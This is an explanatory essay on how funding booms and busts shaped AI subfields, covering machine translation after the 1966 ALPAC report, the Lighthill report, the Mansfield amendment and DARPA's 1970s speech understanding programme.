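# How Funding Booms and Busts Have Changed the Pace of AI Subfields

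## How money can speed up, slow down or redirect research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines with abilities people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 for the workshop, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Since then, AI has gone through several booms, when funding rose quickly, and busts, when it fell quickly. A period of years when funding and interest stay low is called an AI winter. Historians dispute which periods deserve the name, and *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues against applying it to the 1970s.

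Money rarely reaches all of AI evenly. It goes to subfields, which are lines of research with their own methods and communities. Three subfields come up repeatedly, along with one input that all of them need.

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. To teach one to read handwritten digits, researchers feed it thousands of images labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure changes the connections a little after each mistake.

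An expert system applies hand-written rules that its builders took from human specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began in 1972, used such rules to help physicians diagnose blood infections.

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for a user by taking a series of actions. In the 1990s people expected agents to roam computer networks looking for information or good deals.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system. Researchers buy machines or rent them by the hour, so a bigger budget adds compute faster than it adds trained people.

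The main cycles, with rough dates, are these:

- 1950s to 1966: machine translation, meaning programs that translate between human languages, on US government money.
- 1962 to the mid-1970s: general AI research at a few American universities, mostly on money from DARPA, the US defence research agency (ARPA until 1972), and at Edinburgh in Britain.
- About 1980 to the early 1990s: expert systems, and the special computers that ran them.
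- Late 1950s to 1969, and again from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s: neural networks.
- Mid-1990s to the crash of internet shares in 2000: software agents.
- 2012 to the present: deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, a figure that Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, takes from the Stanford AI Index.

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, uses a Japanese convention and counts only three booms, one from the late 1950s, one in the 1980s and the present one. The list above is longer because some subfields had cycles of their own.

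### Three things money can change

Money can change when a result arrives or which approach people pursue. It can also change only who does the work and under what name, leaving the results roughly as they would have been anyway. Popular histories of AI tend to confuse these effects and describe every bust as a period of lost years.

The relational database, which stores information in linked tables, is a fairly clear example of funding changing when a technology arrived. Ted Codd of IBM did the early work, but IBM saw it as a threat to products it already sold. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian US agency that pays for university research, then funded Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong to build a relational system at Berkeley. Stonebraker started a company to sell it, and the National Research Council credits that work with helping to spur IBM's own development. IBM already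 had the idea, so the grants probably made the product arrive sooner.

DARPA changed how researchers approached speech recognition after 1984, when it began testing competing systems each year on common materials. Every participant quickly adopted whatever had scored best. The National Research Council thinks this spread good techniques fast and may also have narrowed the range of things people tried. Moving scientists to new topics is expensive, however. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data on targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate that moving a researcher onto even a slightly different topic takes a substantial amount of funding. Myers also found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost. A funder with a modest budget should therefore expect to attract people who were already close to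 the subject.

Some AI work survives a funding bust under a different label. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for AI in which the money vanished and everybody hurriedly renamed their research projects, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Much of the forecast came true. Some corporate AI groups kept going under other names, and the idea of automating a process with encoded rules came back in the 1990s as "business logic", according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Senator describes grant applicants who avoid the term "AI" after a bust and write "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Counting papers, grants or companies with "AI" in their titles or names will therefore overstate how much work a bust destroyed.

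### How money reaches research

Money affects the pace of research most directly through the number of machines per researcher. In the second half of the 1970s James and Janet Baker, two speech researchers at IBM, had a program that recognised continuous speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It took roughly an hour on an IBM mainframe to decode one sentence. At that speed a test on 100 sentences would take four days, and a second mainframe would double the number of ideas the group could try in a month. University researchers depended on government for such equipment. According to the National Research Council, the federal government funded between 59 and 76 per cent of American universities' spending on computer science research equipment each year from 1981 to 1995.

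Funding increases the supply of researchers slowly, because a doctorate takes years. Federal support for university research in computer science rose from $65 million in 1976 to $350 million in 1995, in constant dollars, and much of it paid graduate students. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in the subject in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. A cut in student places reduces the supply of researchers well after the budget falls, and a later boom cannot reverse this at once. After the bust of the late 1980s, established AI professors mostly stayed where they were, but Communications of the ACM reports that grants became harder to win and that openings for students and postdoctoral researchers declined.

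Money can also keep research on an unpopular idea going. IBM and AT&T both started small AI programmes in the 1950s but scaled them back once they saw that fundamental work might bring in nothing for more than a decade, while DARPA carried on. Having several funders helps because they rarely lose faith at the same time. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research both turned down Stonebraker's database project, but the NSF, an Air Force office and a Navy command funded it. AI had less of this protection than most of computing. Its early work was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and produced little that a company could sell, and Communications of the ACM gives these as the reasons the field was so exposed to the whims of government agencies. Funders who support unpopular ideas for long enough to see one succeed will also have supported several that never do.

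The last channel is deployment to paying users, which brings in revenue and shows researchers where a system fails. It can also bring data. In the 1970s, IBM's speech researchers needed a very large body of English text. Their best source was about 100 million words of legal documents that the firm had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits, work that no research grant would have funded. But spending cannot ensure that customers are able to use a product. The market for expert-system software shrank in large part because most buyers struggled to build the in-house skills the systems required.

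### Four kinds of capital

A subfield's exposure to a bust depends a good deal on whose money it was living on.

Governments stop funding research for political and administrative reasons as well as scientific ones. In the 1960s and 1970s, DARPA could approve a programme budget with two signatures, the office director's and the agency director's, so it could start programmes quickly and presumably stop them quickly too. University research can continue for a while after funding is cut, because professors keep their posts and existing grants run for their full term.

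Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares they hope to sell later at a profit. It reacts to the wider economy within weeks. *Financial Distancing* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) found that early-stage venture activity fell by 38 per cent in the first two months after the Covid pandemic reached the United States, while late-stage activity hardly moved. It also found that early-stage investment had been similarly sensitive in recessions from 1976 to 2017. Downturns also change which kinds of firm get funded. *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) studied four decades of American patents and found that in downturns investors in the start-up hubs shift early-stage funding towards less innovative firms that are nearer to profit.

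Money raised by selling shares to the public can shrink without anyone deciding to withdraw it. When share prices fall, a listed company raises less from each new share, and private companies that had hoped to list postpone doing so. Venture investors are affected quickly, because a listing is one of the main ways they get their money back.

A large company's own profits are the steadiest of the four funding sources, as long as the company dominates its market. AT&T paid for Bell Laboratories out of regulated telephone charges under a government-granted monopoly, an arrangement the National Research Council likens to a tax on consumers. IBM scaled back its long-term research as competition grew, while Microsoft expanded its own as it became dominant. But profits do not protect a project from a change of strategy. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 for Exxon's speech company, and Exxon left the business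 within three years.

The source of research money can affect researchers' patenting and careers. *The Color of Money*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examined what happened to university researchers when federal funding in their narrow field rose or fell. Private money partly made up for a falling federal share, but researchers with more federal money took out fewer patents, were less likely to join an established firm, and were more likely to start a high-tech company or stay in academia.

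### Which came first, the stall or the cut?

Suppose a government agency spends $10 million a year on research into programs that identify smells. In the first three years, the best program's accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent. By the end of year five it has reached only 71. The agency loses patience and cuts the budget to $2 million, and five years later the best program is at 73 per cent. Progress had slowed before the cut, so these figures fit the explanation that the stall caused the cut at least as well as the explanation that the cut caused the stall. Someone who looks only at the cut and what followed will miss the first explanation. Such reverse causation is possible in nearly every AI bust, because funders tend to leave when results disappoint.

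The opposite mistake is to assume the cut did no harm, when the researchers may have been about to break through in year six and the cut scattered them. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what would have happened had the money stayed, which nobody can observe directly. A laboratory abroad that kept its full budget could serve as a comparison. If it too reached only 73 per cent, money was not the obstacle, but if it reached 85, the cut did harm.

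Another way to address the problem is to study funding cuts whose cause lay outside the research. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines one such case, in which political pressure in the United States led the Department of Defense to reduce its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. The number of university scientists, the number of new doctorates and research output then fell. Scientists who had received defence money early in their careers were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry. Some later patented more, but the overall effect on science-linked innovation in related technologies appears to have been negative. This is good evidence that cuts can cause decline, but it covers every science the military funded and gives little indication of how much the cuts affected AI in particular.

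*Crisis Innovation*, by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, compares places that suffered more and less in the Great Depression. It finds that local distress caused a sudden and lasting fall in patents by independent technological entrepreneurs, though innovation as a whole held up better.

### Four questions for each bust

AI's history has few experiments as clean as these, so for most busts the best one can do is ask the same questions about each.

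1. How much money moved, and who moved it? Writers often describe as a collapse what was really a transfer from one purpose to another.
2. How did progress stand just before the money left? Official reviews are a poor guide here, since a funder sometimes commissions one to justify a cut it already wants.
3. What continued in places or firms that kept their money? This comes nearest to the laboratory abroad in the invented example.
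4. What ended the bust, and when? The date depends on the measure. Senator ends the winter that followed expert systems in the mid-1990s, Garvey has it begin to thaw in 1997, and attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point only around 1999.

In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, intended to follow this with five more years, but DARPA ended the programme without the second phase. Progress had not obviously stalled. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the original goals and may have beaten them. But nobody had fully settled the testing rules in advance, and some of DARPA's managers believed the programme had failed.

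Meanwhile, IBM kept funding speech research. The Bakers had developed their statistical method at Carnegie Mellon under the DARPA programme, and took it to IBM in 1975. By 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000. DARPA returned to speech on a large scale that year. In 1997 a company the Bakers had founded began selling dictation software that could follow ordinary continuous speech on a personal computer. DARPA's cut certainly changed who did the work, but it probably did not delay progress by many years. The National Research Council attributes much of the wait to personal computers, which needed much more speed and memory before they could run the statistical method at all.

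## Machine translation after the 1966 ALPAC report

Large-scale American funding of machine translation followed a public demonstration on 7 January 1954. Researchers from IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The demonstration had little scientific value, according to *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001), but it impressed potential funders, as Leon Dostert of Georgetown had intended when he argued for a demonstration. Twelve American research groups started work between 1956 and 1959, according to *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due?* (King, 1984). Most American work was on Russian, for political and military reasons.

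Doubts about machine translation grew before its funding stopped. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had begun research in the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that this pen is an enclosure, because boxes do not fit inside writing pens, and Bar-Hillel thought no program could hold enough knowledge of that kind. Later work showed that he was too pessimistic, but nobody had a good answer at the time.

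Most U.S. funding for machine translation came from the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The three agencies had formed a joint group to coordinate their spending, and the group wanted outside advice. In October 1963 the NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences to appoint a committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. The committee published its findings in November 1966 as *Language and Machines*, usually known as the ALPAC report.

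The ALPAC members decided that agencies could justify funding machine translation research either as good science relevant to their missions or as a likely way to save money or meet a practical need. They judged that most of the funding had been for practical ends, so they evaluated translation as a buyer would.

### Quality, speed and cost

The committee found no shortage of human translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 on contract and used around 300 of them in an average month. Federal agencies spent only about $13 million a year on all translation, so even a very good machine could not have saved them much.

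John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, tested translation quality. He collected six English versions of each of 144 sentences from a Russian book on machines and thought, three by people and three by computers. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the sentences for clarity on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing where each came from. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. Eighteen people who read scientific Russian gave slightly higher marks and ranked the translations in much the same order. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones.

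The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which ran a machine translation service, took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's documents spent most of the 109 days in queues, production and post-editing, in which a person corrects the computer's output.

Post-editing also raised the cost. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation, excluding overheads and equipment. Its own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33, while the Joint Publications Research Service charged the equivalent of $21.60 with overheads included.

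Raw machine output was much cheaper, at $7.63, but it took readers twice as long to read. The committee worked out when the lower price would make up for the lost time:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Raw machine translation cost $13.97 less per 1,000 words than human translation, but each reader needed 0.16 hours to read it instead of 0.08. If a reader's time cost $10 an hour, the extra reading cost 80 cents per reader, so raw output saved money with up to 17 readers and lost money with 18 or more. One agency made 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations, and the ALPAC committee took this as evidence that machine output would nearly always lose money. But the committee counted every copy as a reader, even though it recommended elsewhere checking whether people were reading the translations at all.

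The committee also printed passages from four recent systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration and correctly remarked that the older ones were more readable. One of the newer systems rendered a Russian word in a list of plants as "onion/bow", because the word can mean either. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, called this comparison a major flaw. The newer systems were general ones, some still experimental, working on text they had not been prepared for, while the 1954 program was written only to translate a small set of sentences. The committee did say that the early sentences were simple and selected, and it used them to explain why sponsors had been too hopeful. Its case on quality rests on Carroll's ratings, which this objection does not affect.

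### The recommendations and the money

The committee advised the government to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. It also wanted funding for better ways to evaluate translations and for tools to help human translators. It admired a West German military agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary of each document's technical terms. In a small trial, translators without the glossary needed 66 per cent more time on average.

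Some at the Academy feared that sponsors who read the report by itself would stop funding computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore added an estimate that the field needed $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. The sponsors' figures put spending on machine translation research at $19,806,696 over roughly ten years, or about $2 million a year. On paper, the committee was proposing to redirect this money and perhaps add to it, but government support for machine translation nearly disappeared.

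Hutchins thinks the familiar $20 million figure is too high and puts American spending on American research nearer $12–13 million. The official total included $59,000 for the committee itself, about $35,000 for conferences, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1.36 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. Those items add up to less than $1.6 million, and most of the difference comes from the Air Force's $9.6 million. Perhaps as much as two-thirds of that paid for computer equipment, so the lower total depends on that estimate. Hutchins still agrees that the return was poor.

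### Did the report stop the field?

In its usual form the story is that ALPAC ended machine translation research for twenty years. King wrote that the report "effectively killed" it in the United States. But several large projects were already over:

- The University of Washington and the University of Michigan stopped in 1962.
- Georgetown, for many years the largest group in the country, received nothing after 1963.
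- Harvard stopped in 1964.
- MIT stopped in 1965, though the NSF gave its leader, Victor Yngve, $294,000 that year to continue at the University of Chicago.

Air Force support for machine translation fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, before anyone had asked for the committee that wrote the ALPAC report. It rose to just over $2 million in 1964, the year the Air Force's own translation service became fully operational, and dropped again the next year. Sponsors seem to have been losing patience already, as one would expect if progress had stalled before the report.

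Other work went on after the report. Wayne State University continued its research until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The Georgetown system continued to produce translations at Oak Ridge, a government nuclear laboratory. The Air Force also kept its translation service, and in 1970 replaced the software with Systran, a program by Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project. Toma's earlier company had supplied one of the four sample translations that the committee printed as evidence of failure.

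Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, thought the ALPAC committee's conclusion was not strictly justified but called the funding cut "timely". He thought the existing programmes had already done most of what the computers and linguistics of the day allowed. By 1976 he believed both had advanced enough for a fresh attempt, and he complained that a project at Berkeley had just lost ground for lack of funds. The report therefore probably did more damage by making it hard to restart work in the 1970s than by ending it in 1966.

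### Where the money continued

Canada approved its own machine translation programme in August 1965, just as the Americans were losing interest. According to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, the government committed $1.6 million over five years and hoped eventually to translate Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, between English and French. The programme ran until 1981 without translating any Hansard. By the late 1970s its Montreal team had employed more than 25 linguists, lexicographers and programmers. The team's one practical success was Météo, which went into service in 1976 and translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence. The team next tried aviation manuals but could not handle their long strings of nouns.

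European projects had similar results. A group at Grenoble in France worked from 1960 to 1971 on translating Russian mathematics and physics into French. It tried to convert each sentence into an abstract representation of its meaning before producing the translation, but a failure at any stage left no output. The Texas group had the same problem. Grenoble's next system, Ariane, influenced researchers around the world but never went into regular use. A group at Saarbrücken in West Germany began research in 1967. In the 1980s the European Communities funded Eurotra to translate among all their official languages, but by the end of the decade the project had no prospect of a working system.

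Japan's main effort came in the 1980s, when most of its computer companies sold translation software. Many of these products handled only certain subjects and needed considerable human help before and after translation. Systran was the most commercially successful system. The European Commission bought an English–French version in 1976, and Xerox nearly eliminated post-editing of Systran's output by restricting the words and sentence structures in its manuals.

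Researchers who kept their funding produced useful systems, mostly for narrow subjects or with people correcting the output. None of them achieved good automatic translation of general text, which suggests that American researchers would not have done so in those years even with continued funding. The comparison is imperfect because Canada's first budget was small and, as Hutchins (1990) notes in *Out of the Shadows*, the report affected budgets well beyond the United States. The foreign groups also shared many ideas with the Americans, so they may all have been stuck for the same reason.

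Hutchins argues that ALPAC was right about the quality of machine translation but did lasting harm. The committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored what businesses in a growing world economy might want. Its verdict also influenced people well beyond the sponsors. For years researchers kept quiet about their interest in machine translation, and most outsiders assumed the field had failed. American multilingual research fell behind that of Europe and Japan, and official attitudes began to change only around 1992.

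These views are compatible, because the evidence of harm is more about who did the work than how much progress they made. After American funding for the Texas project ran out, the German company Siemens revived it in 1978, and the resulting system went on sale at the end of the 1980s. By 1984, the main sponsors King listed were the European Community, France, Japan and a German company.

### Statistical translation at IBM

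The approach that finally changed the field came from an American company. IBM had started a speech recognition group in 1972, partly because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. The group treated speech as a garbled signal and searched for the words most likely to have produced it, as its leader, Frederick Jelinek, recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). In the late 1980s Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their colleagues applied the same reasoning to translation. Given a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E that made this product as large as possible:

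P(F | E) × P(E)

P(E) is the probability of E as a piece of English. The program estimates it by counting short sequences of words in English text. P(F | E) is the probability that F is the French translation of E. The program estimates it from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, and the researchers wrote no grammar rules.

IBM's paired sentences came from a magnetic tape it received in the mid-1980s, which held 14 years of Hansard, Canada's parliamentary record, in English and French. By some reports the tape contained more than 100 million words, and nobody is sure who sent it. IBM's system, Candide, acceptably translated almost half of the phrases in a test, which surprised most researchers, but it was still far from a product. When a rival asked Mercer in 1992 how he would deal with the remaining errors, he replied that he did not know whether machine translation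 would succeed, according to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992).

Steady American funding might have brought statistical machine translation sooner, since the idea of using statistics was already available. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had suggested it in 1949, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank, had compiled glossaries from statistical analysis of Russian physics papers.

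Translated text was available too, but on paper. The Joint Publications Research Service published 273,449 pages of translations in the 1964 fiscal year. The Air Force was paying about $4.09 per 1,000 words to type Russian into its computer. At that rate, typing 100 million words would have cost roughly $409,000, about a fifth of an average year's spending on machine translation.

Limited computing power and storage were the harder obstacle. Each grew by a factor of 100,000 or more between Weaver's proposal and 1990. More translation grants would have done little to speed up this growth, since ALPAC found that spending on language processing had played only a minor part in improving computers.

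Sponsors might also have backed the wrong method. Canada had a statistical project from the start, led by Kathleen and Andrew Booth at the University of Saskatchewan. Kathleen Booth recalled that in 1972 theirs was the only group to demonstrate a working program at the annual meeting. The government soon cut the Booths' funding but kept supporting the Montreal team, whose grammatical approach suited officials who wanted polished French. Eurotra's sponsors also chose a grammatical approach.

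With steady funding, an American group might have tried IBM's statistical method in the late 1970s, once speech researchers had worked out the mathematics. The group would also have needed enough computing power and sponsors willing to fund statistical work when most experts favoured grammar. Under those conditions, it would have saved perhaps five or ten years.

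## The cuts of the 1970s in Britain and the United States

Popular histories of AI usually date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980. That account combines three separate events: a critical report to a British research council, an American law on military research, and the end of an American speech recognition programme.

### The Lighthill report

By 1971 the Science Research Council (SRC), a public body that funded university research in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, wanted expensive American computers. The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outside opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics who had founded the study of aerodynamic noise, had never worked on AI. He described his report as a lay person's view, formed after two months of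 reading and talking to researchers. He finished it in July 1972, and the SRC published it the next year with replies from four scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at a particular task, such as reading print or assembling products.
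- Category C was the use of computers to build and test theories of how the brain and nervous system work.
- Category B was a "bridge" between the other two. Its main activity was building robots that imitated human skills, such as coordinating hand and eye, without doing any useful job. He also put chess programs here.

Lighthill thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. He thought B had failed. Since only B connected the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field, and he expected it to split within 25 years.

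Lighthill's main technical argument concerned what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying out sequences of actions soon has too many to try. With ten choices at each step, it must consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve ahead. Faster computers help very little against this kind of growth. Lighthill argued that programs avoided it only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. The best chess programs also relied on human judgement about what makes a position good, and they still played only at the level of an English county club player.

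Some of this has held up well. Lighthill reported a general view that nobody before 2000 would build a broad system that learned for itself from a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. He was wrong on other points. He wrote that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", about a year after DARPA started a programme that would meet most of its targets. He also thought that recognising handwriting was completely out of reach, but a group at AT&T was using neural networks to read handwritten characters in the 1990s.

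In one of the four replies, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended category B and said the letter should stand for "basic" research. But he also thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because Britain had too few good researchers to use it. He wanted to send young people to America and to buy a PDP-10, the computer most American AI researchers used. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions. He compared robots to aircraft designers' wind tunnels, which are tools for testing theories and not ends in themselves.

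Sutherland's reply is the best evidence that British AI was already in difficulty before the cut, because he was arguing for more money. Michie rejected it and cited a favourable assessment of the Edinburgh work by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California.

### Did the council want that answer?

Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the SRC had given him a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM*, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In 1972 a panel of computer professionals reporting to the council's own computing committee had instead recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

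The council probably influenced the report more by choosing Lighthill than by steering his opinion. Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Category B had no practical problem to solve, so he was likely to dislike it.

Agar also found a precedent for Lighthill's three categories. In the mid-1960s Michie had drawn the field for the SRC as a dumbbell, with advanced computing at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Lighthill seems to have taken his categories from Michie's diagram, and they later helped to break up Michie's laboratory.

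### What happened at Edinburgh

Michie's department had serious problems of its own. It had begun in 1966 on a large SRC grant that Michie shared with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to studying the mind, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to understand people. Gregory, who had handled much of the routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that Michie and Longuet-Higgins then quarrelled over administrative work and access to computers, and that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a new department. When the council asked for comments on the report, Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. His reply introduced the term "cognitive science" for the kind of work he thought AI should serve.

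In 1974 the university created a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning, and put Michie in a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex that year. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) describes the years after the report as a lean time for AI throughout Britain. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff, not counting those in Michie's unit.

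Research continued, including work on the robot for a while. Between 1973 and 1976 the Edinburgh team built Freddy II, which could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble them into a toy. Members of the team then wrote a language for instructing assembly robots. In 1977 David Warren and colleagues described a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. This version ran on the type of American computer that Michie had asked for, and it helped bring the language into wide use. In the same year Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading neural network researcher, completed a doctorate on computer vision under Longuet-Higgins's supervision.

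Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, the British government's response to a large Japanese computing project. Needham, who had backed Lighthill ten years earlier, helped write a 1982 report that recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill claimed in a letter that November that his own report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The 1979 staff numbers make it hard to accept that AI flourished there, but the reorganisation does seem to have ended the quarrels. Michie took early retirement and helped found the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

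### The Mansfield amendment of 1969

Writers on AI often say that the Mansfield amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, stopped DARPA from funding open-ended research, but they disagree about whether Congress passed it in 1969 or 1973. The National Research Council identifies it as part of the Defense Authorization Act of 1970, Public Law 91-121, which passed on 19 November 1969. The amendment allowed the Department of Defense to support only basic research with a "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function.

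Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM dates a similar restriction on ARPA to 1973 without naming the law, and connects it with the agency's renaming as DARPA, which happened in 1972. The 1973 date is therefore probably a mistake for 1969. It may have caught on because the Lighthill report came out in 1973, and a single year makes the story simpler to tell.

The correct date of the law affects the argument about causes. If the law dates from 1969, DARPA had been working under it for more than a year when it began the speech programme in 1971, so the law did not prevent a large and ambitious AI project. It did make managers justify their projects by their military use. Lawrence Roberts, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1969, had also begun to give AI its own budget line with separate subprogrammes, which made the spending easier for officials and Congress to examine.

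Gross, Sampat and Zhang found that American science as a whole suffered a severe loss of defence money. The leading AI laboratories escaped most of it. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". Researchers there did have to write more interim reports and promise more tangible results, and many resented it.

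After the Lighthill report, the Department of Defense set up a panel to review DARPA's AI work. The panel included some of the field's major figures and raised some of the same doubts as Lighthill. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, where researchers had built the mobile robot Shakey. Lighthill's influence on this decision is uncertain. The sociologist James Fleck thought the report had sharpened the focus of AI research, while the computer scientist Saul Amarel said it had no effect on the United States. American officials already had a legal reason to prefer practical work, so they probably needed little persuading.

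### The speech understanding programme, 1971 to 1976

Roberts started the speech programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, John Pierce, had also led the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation. Roberts recalled Pierce saying that making a computer understand human speech would be impossible. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but an advisory group that included Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon reduced the goal to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

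The final targets, listed in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), were unusually exact for AI at the time. Within five years, a system had to accept connected speech, in which the speaker does not pause between words, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences, using about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. A machine that ran a million instructions a second would have needed five minutes to process each second of speech.

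The speech programme cost $3 million a year, nearly four times what Project MAC, MIT's main computing programme, had spent annually on AI in the 1960s (about a third of its $2.3 million budget). Five large groups took part, and most tried to use knowledge of grammar and of the subject under discussion. At Carnegie Mellon, Raj Reddy and colleagues built Hearsay, in which separate programs for sounds, words and grammar wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard" and corrected one another.

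James Baker, also at Carnegie Mellon, built a system called Dragon on a different principle. It treated speech as a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden steps in which each word has a certain probability of following the one before it and of producing particular sounds. To interpret a recording, Dragon used the same kind of formula that IBM later used for translation.

This method avoids the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. A five-word sentence from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could be any of 1,000⁵, or a thousand trillion, combinations. But if the probability of each word depends only on the word before it, the program can work through the sentence in order and keep only the best chain leading to each possible word at each position. This takes about 4 × 1,000 × 1,000, or four million, comparisons. Lighthill had thought that machines could learn from a growing number of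 speakers only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

Harpy, the most successful system in the programme, combined Dragon's approach with some ideas from Hearsay. Alspector and Dietterich credit it with beating the programme's goals on time. But it was trained and tested on speech from the same five people, and it could handle only a narrow set of sentences. Another system in the programme, built by SRI with the System Development Corporation, was never tested.

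### Why DARPA did not pay for a second phase

Because there was disagreement over how to test the systems, DARPA's managers could read the same results as success or failure. J. C. R. Licklider, a former head of DARPA's computing office, explained the cut differently. He thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that speech understanding was a little ahead of its time. Some members of Congress had also begun to question AI research, including the work on speech. A system that understood five known people on a single subject, and needed a great deal of computing to do it, was real progress but was difficult to defend as useful to the armed forces.

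IBM continued its research, and Texas Instruments and Exxon's speech subsidiary sold speech products. In 1982 James and Janet Baker founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom projects, government contracts and simpler products that required the speaker to pause between words.

DARPA returned to speech in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a programme for military uses of AI. Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT and the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman took part again, joined by IBM and Dragon. This time DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Dragon won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. In 1988 it demonstrated a personal computer that recognised 8,000 words with pauses between them, and in 1990 it demonstrated one that recognised 5,000 words of continuous speech. Its 1997 dictation program had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a rival a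 few weeks later, and the two firms together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of that year.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

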